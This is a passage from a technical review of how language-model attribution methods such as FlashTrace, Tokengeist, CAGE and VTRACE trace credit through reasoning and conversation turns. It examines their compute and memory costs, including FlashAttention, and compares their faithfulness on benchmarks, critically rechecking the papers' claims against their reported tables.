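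However, the high-flow tokens are mostly punctuation, line breaks, operators and repeated variable names. Blocking a fifth of the text's punctuation might disrupt the model no matter which marks were chosen. Comparing the results with those from blocking random punctuation marks would show how much the flow scores add.

Dong and colleagues gave the 40% of tokens with the highest flow 1.5 times the normal weight in training. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 37.1% to 39.4%. When they selected high-flow tokens only from punctuation and other structural tokens, accuracy rose to 38.8%, so structural tokens account for most of the gain.

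### Tokengeist: recursion over conversation turns

Agents that call tools create longer chains that pass through many messages. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline assistant that promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. The promise depends on an earlier message in which the assistant decided that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance field in a tool result. The assistant had found the booking through a user ID that the customer gave near the start. Single-step attribution gives the highest score to a tool result that confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about eligibility. Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse.

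Tokengeist works with whole turns of the conversation:

1. Score every sentence in the earlier turns with any attribution method, and give each turn the score of its best sentence.
2. Keep the three highest-scoring turns.
3. Stop at turns from the user or the system prompt, which are original sources.
4. From a tool result, go to the assistant turn that called the tool.
5. Treat each assistant turn as a new target and start again, up to a depth of eight.
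6. Remove links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

If the tokens in the small example were turns, Tokengeist would return the chain from the answer through r2 and r1 to p1. The chain is easier to read than a table of scores, but it would omit p2 and would not show how much each link contributed.

To test the method, Tang and colleagues built MTCABench, which has 3,970 target spans from 685 conversations and annotated dependency graphs up to 17 steps deep. They report that recursion raised source recall, the share of original sources found, from 11–38% to 82–94%. The 11–38% range excludes some higher starting recalls, such as the 52% that AttnTrace reached without recursion on one set of conversations.

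The table shows results for the larger set, TauBench, in percent. Attention and AttnTrace use Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic search ranks text by similarity of meaning. Turn F1 and link F1 combine precision and recall, so returning wrong turns or links also lowers the score.

| Base method | Source recall, one step | Source recall, recursive | Turn F1, one step | Turn F1, recursive | Link F1, one step | Link F1, recursive |
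|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 18.6 | 89.1 | 24.4 | 67.8 | 20.3 | 52.5 |
| AttnTrace | 35.5 | 76.8 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Semantic search | 39.8 | 76.5 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Recall alone overstates the benefit of recursion, because a recursive search returns more turns. Recursion roughly doubled recall for AttnTrace and semantic search, but both remained poor at finding the right links. Link F1 also overstates the benefit, since a one-step method cannot return links between earlier turns. Turn F1 is the fairest of the three measures, and recursion nearly tripled it for average attention.

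Tracing tool results back to their calls also helps, but it accounts for little of the improvement from full recursion. When Tang and colleagues added only that rule to one-step attribution, source recall on TauBench rose by at most 4 points, compared with 33 to 71 points for full recursion.

These tests show whether Tokengeist can reconstruct where information came from, which is not quite the same as what influenced the model. Language models produced the annotated graphs, and people checked a sample. GPT-4.1 wrote the TauBench conversations that Llama and Qwen traced, but recursion kept its advantage when those two models traced conversations they had generated themselves. The annotations describe how the text fits together, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't reveal the model's internal causes.

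### Is one hop enough?

Pan and colleagues argue that one hop usually resolves the dependencies in a chain of reasoning. Their evidence is a test of FlashTrace on 100 MoreHopQA examples.

| Hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Pan and colleagues write that attribution without hops performs poorly and that one hop improves faithfulness significantly. The table doesn't support either claim. One hop makes RISE slightly worse and improves MAS by only 0.004. On the same dataset, Walker and Ewetz found that such scores vary between examples with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to 0.2, so an average over 100 examples has an uncertainty of about 0.01 to 0.02. A paired comparison could be more precise, but Pan and colleagues don't report one.

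They also show that the reasoning's share of the credit falls after a hop. Some decrease is unavoidable with any method of this kind, because a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the decrease doesn't show that the credit reached the right part of the input.

Absorption does not harm RISE if the small amount of direct credit already ranks the input correctly. Tracing then cannot improve the ranking, which may be the case for FlashTrace on MoreHopQA.

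Variable tracking would be a better test of hops, but Pan and colleagues did not test FlashTrace on it without a hop, so the hop's contribution is unknown. With one hop, FlashTrace recovered 76% of the evidence for chains of four assignments, falling to 51% for chains of ten, while no other method recovered more than 25%. One hop may be too few for long chains, although longer chains also have more evidence to fit into the top tenth of the ranking.

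Yuan and colleagues argue for using all paths. In one of their examples, the evidence was an officer's cap in a photograph, which influenced the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct credit, 51st when they followed only the strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all the paths.

That example was selected, but the averages show the same pattern. The image got 0.7% of the answer's credit directly, 1.6% with paths of up to two links (the equivalent of one hop), 6.2% with up to eight links, and 8.5% with all paths. Giving the image more credit isn't necessarily more accurate, so the deletion tests matter more. Without the path sum, VTRACE's deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273 for image and text together, and from 0.327 to 0.362 for the image alone. These tests attributed the whole response, so even the direct scores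 included the input's influence on each reasoning token.

The choice of task is a more likely reason for FlashTrace's small gain than the scoring rule alone, since Information Flow Routes, its close relative, did benefit from the path sum in Yuan and colleagues' tests. On MoreHopQA with Qwen3 8B, the same dataset and model that Pan and colleagues used, CAGE improved the RISE score of ablation by 25% but that of attention × Integrated Gradients by only 4%. Methods that use attention may have little to gain there.

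FlashTrace therefore seems adequate on short questions of this kind with either one hop or none. For longer chains, the evidence favours following more paths. Once a program has built a table of links between all tokens, adding up all the paths takes little extra work, so there is little reason to stop at one hop. FlashTrace needs another pass for each hop, so a sensible rule would be to continue until only a small share of the credit remains on the reasoning.

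### What the path calculations assume

All the path calculations divide credit in fixed proportions. When r2 draws on r1, they split the credit passing through r1 between p1 and p2 in the same nine-to-one ratio in which r1 received their contributions. But r2 might have used only the part of r1 that came from p2. In that case p1 should get 22% of the credit, not 80%, even though every number in the table of links stays the same.

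This matters more when the units are large. If a sentence of reasoning states both when an expedition left and in which direction, and the answer uses only the direction, CAGE still passes credit to the source of the date. This may have happened in an example from Walker and Ewetz, who asked a model to list three of the facts in its prompt and then used CAGE to explain the last two it listed. CAGE also gave credit to the first listed fact, and they suggest that the model was keeping track of which facts it had already used. That is possible, but CAGE would give the same result if the later sentences had only copied the first one's format.

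Dropping negative scores can hide sources that helped. Suppose a sentence in the prompt made a wrong guess in the reasoning less likely, and that guess made the correct answer less likely. The sentence helped the answer, but both links are negative, so CAGE gives it no credit for this. Walker and Ewetz argue that keeping negative links makes the totals unstable, as signs flip from one step to the next and credits cancel.

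Making each row sum to one stops credit from growing along long paths, but it assumes that the earlier text fully explains every generated token. A reasoning step may instead state a fact the model learned in training, such as the boiling point of water. CAGE would still divide all of that step's credit among earlier sentences, however little they influenced it.

Walker and Ewetz tested both choices on 100 MoreHopQA examples with Qwen3 8B. The table gives RISE scores.

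| Version | Ablation | Attention × Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE, no negative scores, rows sum to one | 0.186 | 0.351 |
| CAGE, no negative scores | 0.212 | 0.346 |
| CAGE, raw scores | 0.214 | 0.354 |

Relaxing either rule made the scores worse with ablation. With attention × Integrated Gradients, leaving the rows unnormalised was slightly better, contrary to their conclusion that relaxing either rule consistently makes the scores worse. The best treatment may therefore depend on the base method.

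A more direct test would remove part of the prompt and let the model write its reasoning again. The change in the answer would include effects that pass through the choice of words in the reasoning. The test would need many samples because the reasoning varies between runs. Dong and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it checks which tokens carry the flow, not whether each part of the prompt receives the correct credit.

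## How do time and memory grow with output and context length?

FlashTrace computed attributions for a 5,000-token span more than 130 times as fast as a token-by-token loop. For short answers it was only about 1.4 times as fast, and AttnLRP was faster than both. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because many attribution programs store tables of attention weights that grow with the square of the text's length.

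### What each method has to compute

The table counts the work needed to explain a span of $M$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens and then trace the credit back through $K$ hops. $S$ is the number of sources and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. For simplicity, the span explained at each hop has the same length. The counts assume that the attention weights are already available and that the program explains the whole span at once if the method allows it.

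| Method | Runs of the model | Scoring work per layer | Memory that grows with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 1 forward, $K+1$ backward | – | $LND$ |
| AttnLRP | 1 forward, $K+1$ backward | – | $LND$ |
| Leave-one-out | $S+1$ forward | – | $ND$ |
| Proximity, token by token | 1 forward | $(K+1)(ND^2 + HMND)$ | $LND$ |
| FlashTrace | 1 forward | $(K+1)(ND^2 + HN(M+D))$ | $LND$ |
| AT2 | 1 forward | $(K+1)\,HMN$ | $LND$ |
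| Full pairwise matrix | 1 forward | $ND^2 + N^2D$ | $LND + N^2$ |

Leave-one-out needs no extra passes for hops if $S$ includes the pieces of reasoning. A pairwise matrix needs none either, because it already contains every link. AT2 also requires training runs once per model. The hop counts for gradients, AttnLRP and AT2 are extrapolated from FlashTrace's procedure.

Methods that need a similar number of passes, such as gradients, LRP and AttnLRP, can take very different amounts of time. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that time and memory depend on how efficiently each method is implemented.

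### Long targets and short answers

Pan and colleagues timed the methods on five Nvidia A800 GPUs with 400 GB of memory in total. They varied either the input or the generated text from 10 to 5,000 tokens and held the other at 100. The 130-fold figure comes from the test with a 5,000-token target, where FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and Information Flow Routes (IFR), run separately for each target token, took over 38 minutes.

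At 38 minutes, the loop takes about 0.46 seconds per target token. With a 130-fold speedup, FlashTrace would take about 17.5 seconds, as long as the loop needs for 38 tokens. If the target were 100 tokens in a text of the same total length, the loop would take about 46 seconds, and FlashTrace would be only two or three times as fast. By these rough estimates, the speedup depends heavily on the length of the target.

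The gain is also far smaller than the 2,252-fold reduction in the operation count. That count excludes the forward pass and the computation of the value vectors.

The HotpotQA timings are closer to ordinary question answering. The table gives seconds per example.

| Method | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.19 | 2.63 |
| IFR, token by token | 5.10 | 12.71 |
| FlashTrace | 3.58 | 9.12 |

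HotpotQA answers are usually a name or a short phrase, and the looped methods explained only the answer. IFR therefore repeated its computation for only a few tokens, while FlashTrace made one pass for the answer and another for the reasoning. FlashTrace's total running time grew faster than linearly over this range, increasing by a factor of about 2.5 when the context doubled.

AttnLRP was three times as fast as FlashTrace here, and its lead would grow on a long target because a single backward pass can explain the whole span. That pass should take no longer than the 2.63 seconds AttnLRP needed for a whole answer at 4,096 tokens. Even if its time grew with the square of the length, it would take about 4 seconds at 5,100 tokens, against FlashTrace's 17.5. This is only an estimate, because the two tests may have used different hardware and Pan and colleagues did not time AttnLRP this way.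 It suggests that the 130-fold advantage is over looped proximity scores, not over every existing method.

They also compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive version of IFR that attributes every reasoning token separately at each hop. On MoreHopQA, the exhaustive version took 11.2 seconds and FlashTrace took 0.72, a 16-fold difference. The caption describes this as a reduction from hours to seconds, but both times listed below it are under 12 seconds.

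According to Pan and colleagues, each hop needs about as much computation as a forward pass, but in practice it seems to take much longer. At the peak speed of an A100 GPU, which does arithmetic as fast as an A800, a forward pass of Qwen3 8B over 2,048 tokens would take about 0.1 seconds. FlashTrace took 3.58 seconds for the forward pass and two rounds of scoring. Real programs never reach peak speed, but the gap is large enough that a better implementation could probably run several times faster.

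### Attention maps outgrow the GPU

FlashTrace needs to know how much attention each target token paid to each source. The simplest way to provide this is to store every head's attention map, a table of $N \times N$ weights, during the forward pass. The number of entries is

$$L \cdot H \cdot N^2 .$$

Qwen3 8B has 36 layers with 32 heads each, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At 2,048 tokens, its attention maps have $36 \times 32 \times 2{,}048^2$ entries, or about 4.8 billion. At two bytes per entry, they take 9 GiB (about 9.7 GB). The model's native context length is 32,768 tokens (*CompKV*, 2026), which is 16 times as long, so the maps take 256 times as much memory.

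| Stored by Qwen3 8B, two bytes per number | 2,048 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | about 15 GiB | about 15 GiB |
| Keys and values cached for generation | 0.28 GiB | 4.5 GiB |
| Attention maps | 9 GiB | 2,304 GiB |

The attention maps for the longer text would fill 31 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Half of the entries are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones, but ordinary programs store the full square. Qwen3 8B shares each set of keys and values among four heads, which makes the cache smaller but doesn't shrink the maps, since each head still computes its own attention weights.

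Pan and colleagues describe FlashTrace's working memory as proportional to $N + D$, but this excludes the attention maps. FlashTrace does avoid one large use of memory in a vectorised loop, which can hold a separate $D$-number vector for every source-target pair. With 8,000 sources, 1,000 targets and a width of 4,096, those vectors would take about 66 GB for a single head.

Some of the memory problems in the paper's comparison probably came from how the methods were implemented. Integrated Gradients ran out of memory on most of the RULER samples, which were only 1,024 tokens long. Processing the interpolation points one at a time takes hardly more memory than a single gradient computation, so the implementation probably processed many points together. Ablation also ran out of memory on longer texts, although it needs only forward passes.

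### How FlashAttention avoids the maps

Modern software for running language models usually doesn't store the attention maps. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory on the chip. On an A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and transfers up to 2 TB per second. Each of the 108 processors has only 192 KB of on-chip memory, but together these memories transfer about 19 TB per second. A standard attention program spends much of its time moving data, because it writes the raw scores to main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the value vectors.

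*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) divides the computation into blocks small enough for on-chip memory. It computes one block of scores, uses it to update the output, and discards it. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which isn't known until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps a running sum and rescales the output as it goes.

Suppose the exponentials of three raw scores are 1, 3 and 4, and the value vectors are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30. After a first block with two tokens, the sum is 4 and the output is $(1 \times 10 + 3 \times 20)/4 = 17.5$. The third token raises the sum to 8, and the new output is

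$$\frac{4 \times 17.5 + 4 \times 30}{8} = 23.75 ,$$

exactly what the full row would give. (The real program also subtracts the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

FlashAttention computes exact attention with memory that grows linearly with the length of the text. The number of operations still grows with the square of the length, as the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) confirms for the whole FlashAttention family.

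To compute gradients, the program needs the attention weights again, so it recomputes them block by block. On GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, this raised the arithmetic for a forward and backward pass from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations. But traffic to main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

### Recomputing only the weights that matter

Attribution programs can use the same idea. For each row, *FlashAttention-2* (2023) stores a single number, the logarithm $\ell_i$ of the sum of exponentials. With this number, a program can recover any attention weight from the query vector $q_i$ and the key vector $k_j$:

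$$\alpha_{i,j} = \exp\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} - \ell_i\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a head.

FlashTrace uses the layers one at a time, so it can recompute a layer's weights, use them and discard them. When Pan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B with 2,048 tokens, it cut peak memory from 35.43 to 13.43 GiB but raised the running time by 42%, from 1.98 to 2.81 seconds. Qwen3 4B has as many layers and heads as the 8B model, so its maps should also take 9 GiB, but the saving was 22 GiB. Perhaps the original program stored the maps with four bytes per number, or kept extra copies.

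For very long texts, processing one layer at a time still takes too much memory. At 32,768 tokens, the attention maps of a single layer of Qwen3 8B take 64 GiB. But FlashTrace needs only the rows for the target span, which take about 2 GiB per layer for a 1,000-token span, and it can process those in blocks too. Summing the rows leaves one number per head and source token, or 75 MB for all 36 layers. The first attribution pass could do this summing during the forward pass. A later hop needs the rows for the reasoning again, because it weights them by scores that weren't available then.

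Recomputing the rows brings back a term that FlashTrace had removed, because each head has to compute a dot product between each of the $M$ target tokens and each of the $N$ sources. Over all the heads in a layer of Qwen3 8B, that takes $M \cdot N \cdot D$ multiplications. With 8,000 sources and 1,000 targets, this adds about 33 billion multiplications per layer to the 136 billion operations that FlashTrace already needs.

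An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second in matrix multiplication but only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so *FlashAttention-2* counts each of the other operations as taking 16 times as long. The loop over target tokens uses this slower arithmetic to subtract vectors and add up absolute values, separately for each head. At peak speed, recomputing the attention rows with matrix multiplication would take about 0.2 milliseconds per layer, while the loop's subtractions and additions would take about 110 milliseconds.

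The imbalance persists on newer hardware. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, report that normalisation and data movement can limit attention programs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs even when the matrix multiplications run efficiently. A redesign that included a simpler softmax raised forward-pass throughput by 13.0% for attention without a causal mask. AT2 provides more direct evidence that recomputing takes little time, because the short running times that Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured include the recomputation.

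### Memory for gradients and relevance

A backward pass has to keep or recompute vectors from every layer, so gradients and AttnLRP usually need more memory than a forward pass. Neither method has to store the attention maps, because FlashAttention includes a backward pass.

This should also be possible for AttnLRP, although AttnLRP changes the gradients. It splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the value vectors, then splits the weights' half equally between the queries and keys. This means multiplying the value vectors' gradients by one half and those of the queries and keys by one quarter. A program can apply these factors outside the attention computation, without changing FlashAttention.

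The programs that researchers have compared may not do this. Yuan and colleagues measured 87 GB for AttnLRP at around 3,000 tokens on a single 96 GB GPU, so a much longer text would not have fitted. By contrast, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP on agent transcripts averaging 12,374 tokens. To find out why Qwen3 4B had chosen a wrong token over a better one, they explained the difference between the two logits with a single backward pass. Storing all the attention maps for a transcript of average length would have taken about 350 GB.

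### Scores for every pair of tokens

Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each target token to produce a pairwise matrix. A graph that also links the vectors in neighbouring layers takes even more computation, because every vector is a possible target. With a 12,374-token transcript and 36 layers, there are about 445,000 vectors. Tan and colleagues made such graphs practical by packing several targets into each backward pass and skipping those with little relevance. Packing makes better use of the GPU, but each target still needs its own arithmetic.

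VTRACE computes the whole matrix directly from the model's vectors. Yuan and colleagues report a typical running time of 0.24 seconds for one target span and 0.26 seconds for every generated token. Once the matrix exists, explaining another token takes almost no extra computation. They used a newer GPU and different texts, so these times are not directly comparable with FlashTrace's 3.58 seconds. In their comparison with AttnLRP, they also count one backward pass per target token, which exaggerates AttnLRP's time for a whole span.

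VTRACE can be this fast because it measures contributions with inner products, which a GPU can compute as matrix multiplications. The order of the steps also matters. If $u_i$ is the short value vector of source $i$ in one head, $W_O$ is the matrix that expands it to the full width, and $\Delta_j$ is the attention update at token $j$, then

$$\langle u_i W_O,\; \Delta_j \rangle = \langle u_i,\; \Delta_j W_O^{\top} \rangle .$$

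The left side compares vectors of 4,096 numbers for every pair of tokens in every head. The right side first shortens each update to 128 numbers, so the comparisons take 1/32 as much computation. The published pseudocode follows the left side, but a program can use either. The L1 norm in proximity scores has no such shortcut, so a full matrix of proximity scores takes much more computation.

VTRACE used 31 GB of memory at around 3,000 tokens. Its pseudocode starts from stored attention weights, but storing all the attention maps at that length would take about 21 GB, on top of at least 16 GB for the model, so the measured program can't have held all the maps at once. The finished matrix is far smaller than the maps because it averages over the layers and combines the heads. At four bytes per number, it would take only 4 GiB even at 32,768 tokens.

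Adding up the paths could become the next bottleneck. The pseudocode inverts an $N \times N$ matrix, which takes work proportional to $N^3$, or about 35 trillion operations at 32,768 tokens without optimization. But VTRACE's scores use only two sets of totals from the result, the credit that reaches each token and the credit each token sends to the target. As with CAGE, a program can compute each set by going through the tokens once in order, without inverting the matrix. This takes about $N^2$ operations, or roughly a billion.

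## How much faithfulness does the faster computation cost?

In the most direct test so far, FlashTrace ran 16 times as fast as a version that traces every reasoning token separately, but its faithfulness scores were 6% to 10% worse. It usually scores better than older methods, though parts of those comparisons favour it. In tests by other researchers, it also scored better than Information Flow Routes (IFR), the method it builds on, but worse than two newer methods.

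### FlashTrace against its slow version

The slow version, called exhaustive token-level rollout, uses IFR and never adds up the vectors of different target tokens. Pan and colleagues used both versions to explain answers to 100 MoreHopQA questions.

| Method | Seconds per example | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive rollout | 11.2 | 0.116 | 0.193 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.72 | 0.128 | 0.205 |

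Lower is better for both scores. Pan and colleagues conclude that FlashTrace matches the exhaustive version. The gap of 0.012 could be due to chance, because an average over 100 of these examples is uncertain by about 0.01 to 0.02. For the same reason, the real loss could be twice as large.

Pan and colleagues also describe the rollout as a theoretical upper bound, but it is at most an upper bound for methods that use the same proximity scores. On the 95 released MoreHopQA examples, Liang and colleagues measured a RISE of 0.070 for DeltaTrace, their method based on the difference between two runs.

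In a lay summary for the conference, Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace is over 130 times faster than previous methods and more faithful. The evidence for each claim comes from a different test, whereas the rollout comparison measured speed and faithfulness on the same task.

### Where the loss appears

Two more MoreHopQA results help show where faithfulness is lost. They come from IFR averaged over the answer tokens and FlashTrace without hops, neither of which traces credit through the reasoning.

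| Treatment of target tokens | RISE, direct | RISE, traced | MAS, direct | MAS, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.228 | 0.193 |
| Summed first | 0.127 | 0.128 | 0.209 | 0.205 |

The bottom row is better for direct attribution and worse only with tracing, so summing first does not always lose information. Following the reasoning improved the token-by-token method's RISE by 0.030 but did not improve FlashTrace's.

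Length may explain this, since direct attribution sums over a short answer, while a hop sums over the whole chain of reasoning, which contains many more unrelated vectors. The one-hop limit is a less likely cause, because further hops didn't improve FlashTrace's RISE. However, the four results come from different experiments in the paper, and the differences are about as large as the uncertainty.

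### FlashTrace against older methods

The next table compares FlashTrace with IFR, the strongest older method overall, on Pan and colleagues' main benchmarks. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find the numbers for two, four or eight keys, or all the numbers for one key. Recovery rates are percentages, and higher is better.

| Task | Recovery, IFR | Recovery, FlashTrace | RISE, IFR | RISE, FlashTrace | MAS, IFR | MAS, FlashTrace |
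|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 47.1 | 48.3 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.163 |
| 4 keys | 32.8 | 41.3 | 0.115 | 0.113 | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| 8 keys | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0.371 | 0.352 | 0.460 | 0.427 |
| 2 values | 57.5 | 55.6 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.134 | 0.157 |
| 4 values | 45.2 | 51.6 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.142 | 0.160 |
| 8 values | 17.9 | 20.4 | 0.205 | 0.183 | 0.275 | 0.248 |
| Variables, 2 steps, 3 chains | 13.6 | 69.8 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.231 | 0.187 |
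| Variables, 4 steps | 25.3 | 75.5 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Variables, 6 steps | 20.2 | 65.9 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.173 | 0.179 |
| Variables, 10 steps | 15.5 | 51.4 | 0.153 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.198 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 38.4 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.166 | 0.128 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.354 | 0.348 | 0.490 | 0.446 |
| MoreHopQA | – | – | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.228 | 0.205 |

The results on the six plain retrieval tasks are mixed. FlashTrace has a slightly better RISE on most of them, but IFR has the better MAS on four and recovers more evidence on one. Over all ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks, the average RISE is 0.136 for FlashTrace and 0.145 for IFR, and the average MAS is 0.208 for both.

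FlashTrace's clearest deletion result is on HotpotQA, where its RISE is less than half of IFR's. On MATH, all six methods have RISE scores between 0.348 and 0.388, so that test hardly separates them.

The advantage was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, so the results don't depend on one model family. FlashTrace's average RISE on the RULER tasks was 0.171, compared with 0.206 for IFR and 0.398 for AttnLRP. Its MAS was 0.231, compared with 0.298 for IFR and 0.683 for AttnLRP. On MATH, its RISE was 0.391, compared with 0.435 for IFR.

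### Which tokens compete for the top tenth

The largest gaps in the table are in recovery on variable tracking, but RISE and MAS scores differ little on the same tasks. A later test, in which Liang and colleagues ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage, suggests why. Pan and colleagues had ranked the whole input. Both teams used a cut-off of 10% for the tasks with two and four steps.

| Task | IFR, whole input | IFR, passage only | FlashTrace, whole input | FlashTrace, passage only |
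|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables, 2 steps, 3 chains | 13.6 | 81.2 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Variables, 4 steps | 25.3 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 68.3 |

IFR had ranked the evidence well within the passage, but other parts of the input, presumably the instructions and the question, had ranked higher. AttnLRP improved just as much, from 21.2% to 83.4% on the first task. Liang and colleagues used cut-offs of 20% and 30% for the longer chains. Across all four tasks, IFR averaged 79.4%, AttnLRP 79.0% and FlashTrace 76.6%.

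A method may be right to rank the instructions highly, because a model that has to trace variables depends on being told to do so, and a faithful method should reflect this. The original recovery rates penalise such a ranking anyway. That penalty may also explain why IFR recovered only 1.2% of the evidence in the task with eight keys, far less than a random ranking would. The question in that task names all eight keys, and those words could have filled much of the top tenth of the ranking.

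The recovery results on HotpotQA also changed. Liang and colleagues ranked whole sentences and counted a success only if the top-ranked 30% of the passage contained every supporting fact. AttnLRP succeeded on 42 of 48 examples, IFR on 41 and FlashTrace on 36. That reverses the original order, although the sample is small. Liang and colleagues also ran FlashTrace with three hops in these recovery tests, while the original paper used one. On five of the six retrieval tasks, FlashTrace recovered slightly less evidence with three hops than Pan and colleagues had reported with one, so the extra hops may have hurt its recovery a little.

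### Short contexts and correct answers

FlashTrace is meant for long texts, but the main retrieval and variable-tracking tests used contexts of only 1,024 tokens. These tests also included only questions that the model answered correctly, usually 100 per task. To address both concerns, Pan and colleagues ran additional tests on HotpotQA that used longer contexts and included wrong answers.

| Method | RISE, 2,048 tokens | RISE, 4,096 tokens | MAS, 2,048 tokens | MAS, 4,096 tokens |
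|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.383 | 0.232 | 0.544 | 0.291 |
| IFR | 0.059 | 0.040 | 0.139 | 0.115 |
| FlashTrace | 0.036 | 0.025 | 0.118 | 0.106 |

FlashTrace still leads when wrong answers are included, so the filter does not explain its good results on HotpotQA. Yuan and colleagues, who also kept wrong answers, found much the same in models that read images. On three datasets, FlashTrace's combined image and text deletion scores were slightly better on incorrect answers than on correct ones.

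The results for longer contexts are less convincing. Pan and colleagues say that FlashTrace's faithfulness improves as the text grows, but IFR's scores improve too, and the larger deletion steps make the test coarser. With 20 steps, the lowest possible RISE under the trapezoidal rule is 0.025, because the curve must start at 1. If the test used that rule, FlashTrace reached the minimum, and the test could not detect any further improvement.

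### Explaining one thing and testing another

In the main comparison, the older methods explained only the answer, while the deletion test also covered the reasoning. Rescaling those methods' input scores, as Pan and colleagues did, doesn't correct for this, because it doesn't change how the input tokens rank. If a condition in a mathematics problem affects several steps of the solution but has little direct effect on the final number, it still ranks low. FlashTrace also starts from the answer, but its hop adds credit from the reasoning.

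This mismatch can't explain everything. FlashTrace without hops also explains only the answer, and on MoreHopQA it still had a better RISE than IFR.

The mismatch matters most in the code test, where Qwen3 8B wrote solutions to 133 Python exercises and the attribution methods had to trace the code back to the instructions and the existing file.

| Method | Text explained | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
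| IFR | Last line | 0.710 | 0.782 |
| IFR | Average over tokens | 0.707 | 0.773 |
| FlashTrace | All the generated code | 0.013 | 0.173 |

According to the accompanying text, the IFR baselines explain only the final line. In Python, that line is often a return statement, which depends mostly on the lines just above it and contains little of what the instructions asked for. RISE would be about 0.5 if each deletion reduced the probability equally, so IFR's rankings put much of the important input near the bottom.

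FlashTrace's 0.013 is also below 0.025, the minimum for 20 steps under the trapezoidal rule, so this test probably used a different number of steps or a different formula. The results are good evidence for explaining all of the code instead of only its last line. They give almost no evidence about whether summing first is better than looping, because nobody ran the loop over all the code.

### An outside comparison on images and text

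Yuan and colleagues avoided the mismatch by having every method explain the complete response. They compared their method, VTRACE, with seven others on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. In one setting they removed or restored only image patches, and in the other they did so with both patches and words. The table shows their RISE scores averaged over the six benchmarks. Higher is better for insertion and lower is better for deletion.

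| Method | Insertion, image | Deletion, image | Insertion, both | Deletion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| FlowTracer | 0.563 | 0.397 | 0.526 | 0.253 |
| Attention rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| HETA | 0.524 | 0.449 | 0.514 | 0.269 |
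| ReAGent | 0.509 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 0.331 |

FlashTrace is the best of the older methods when images and text are ranked together. It beats AttnLRP on deletion in five of the six benchmarks, and AttnLRP wins on VisualPuzzles, a set of logic puzzles. The two methods are about equal when only image patches are ranked. AttnLRP has the better deletion score on MMStar, MMMU-Pro and VisualPuzzles, and FlashTrace has the better score on MathVista, MMMU and MathVerse.

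AttnLRP did far worse than IFR in Pan and colleagues' tests, with an average RISE (lower is better) of 0.279 against 0.145 on their ten retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. Here it does slightly better than IFR. Explaining the whole response probably helped, though the models and tasks also changed. AttnLRP's poor results in the original comparison are therefore weak evidence against it.

The comparison with IFR is more favourable to FlashTrace. Yuan and colleagues also tested three other models on three benchmarks each, bringing the total to 15 combinations of model and benchmark. FlashTrace had a better deletion score than IFR in all 15 for image and text together, and in 14 for image patches alone. The advantage was usually small and the tests overlap, but these results would be hard to explain if summing seriously reduced faithfulness. FlashTrace may also have gained from its hops,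 so the results don't isolate the effect of summing.

Yuan and colleagues had an interest in VTRACE doing well but no obvious reason to favour FlashTrace over IFR. VTRACE was best in every column for Qwen3-VL-8B. On InternVL3.5-8B, however, FlashTrace narrowly beat it on MMStar deletion for image and text together (0.101 to 0.103), and attention rollout beat it on VisualPuzzles insertion for images (0.622 to 0.617).

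Part of VTRACE's lead might come from its calibration step, which masks the image and the text and measures the effect on the response, much as the test does. In an ablation, removing this step worsened the deletion score for image and text together from 0.187 to 0.200. The step doesn't affect the ranking of image patches alone, where VTRACE also leads, so calibration can't be the main reason for the lead.

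### Faster without being less faithful?

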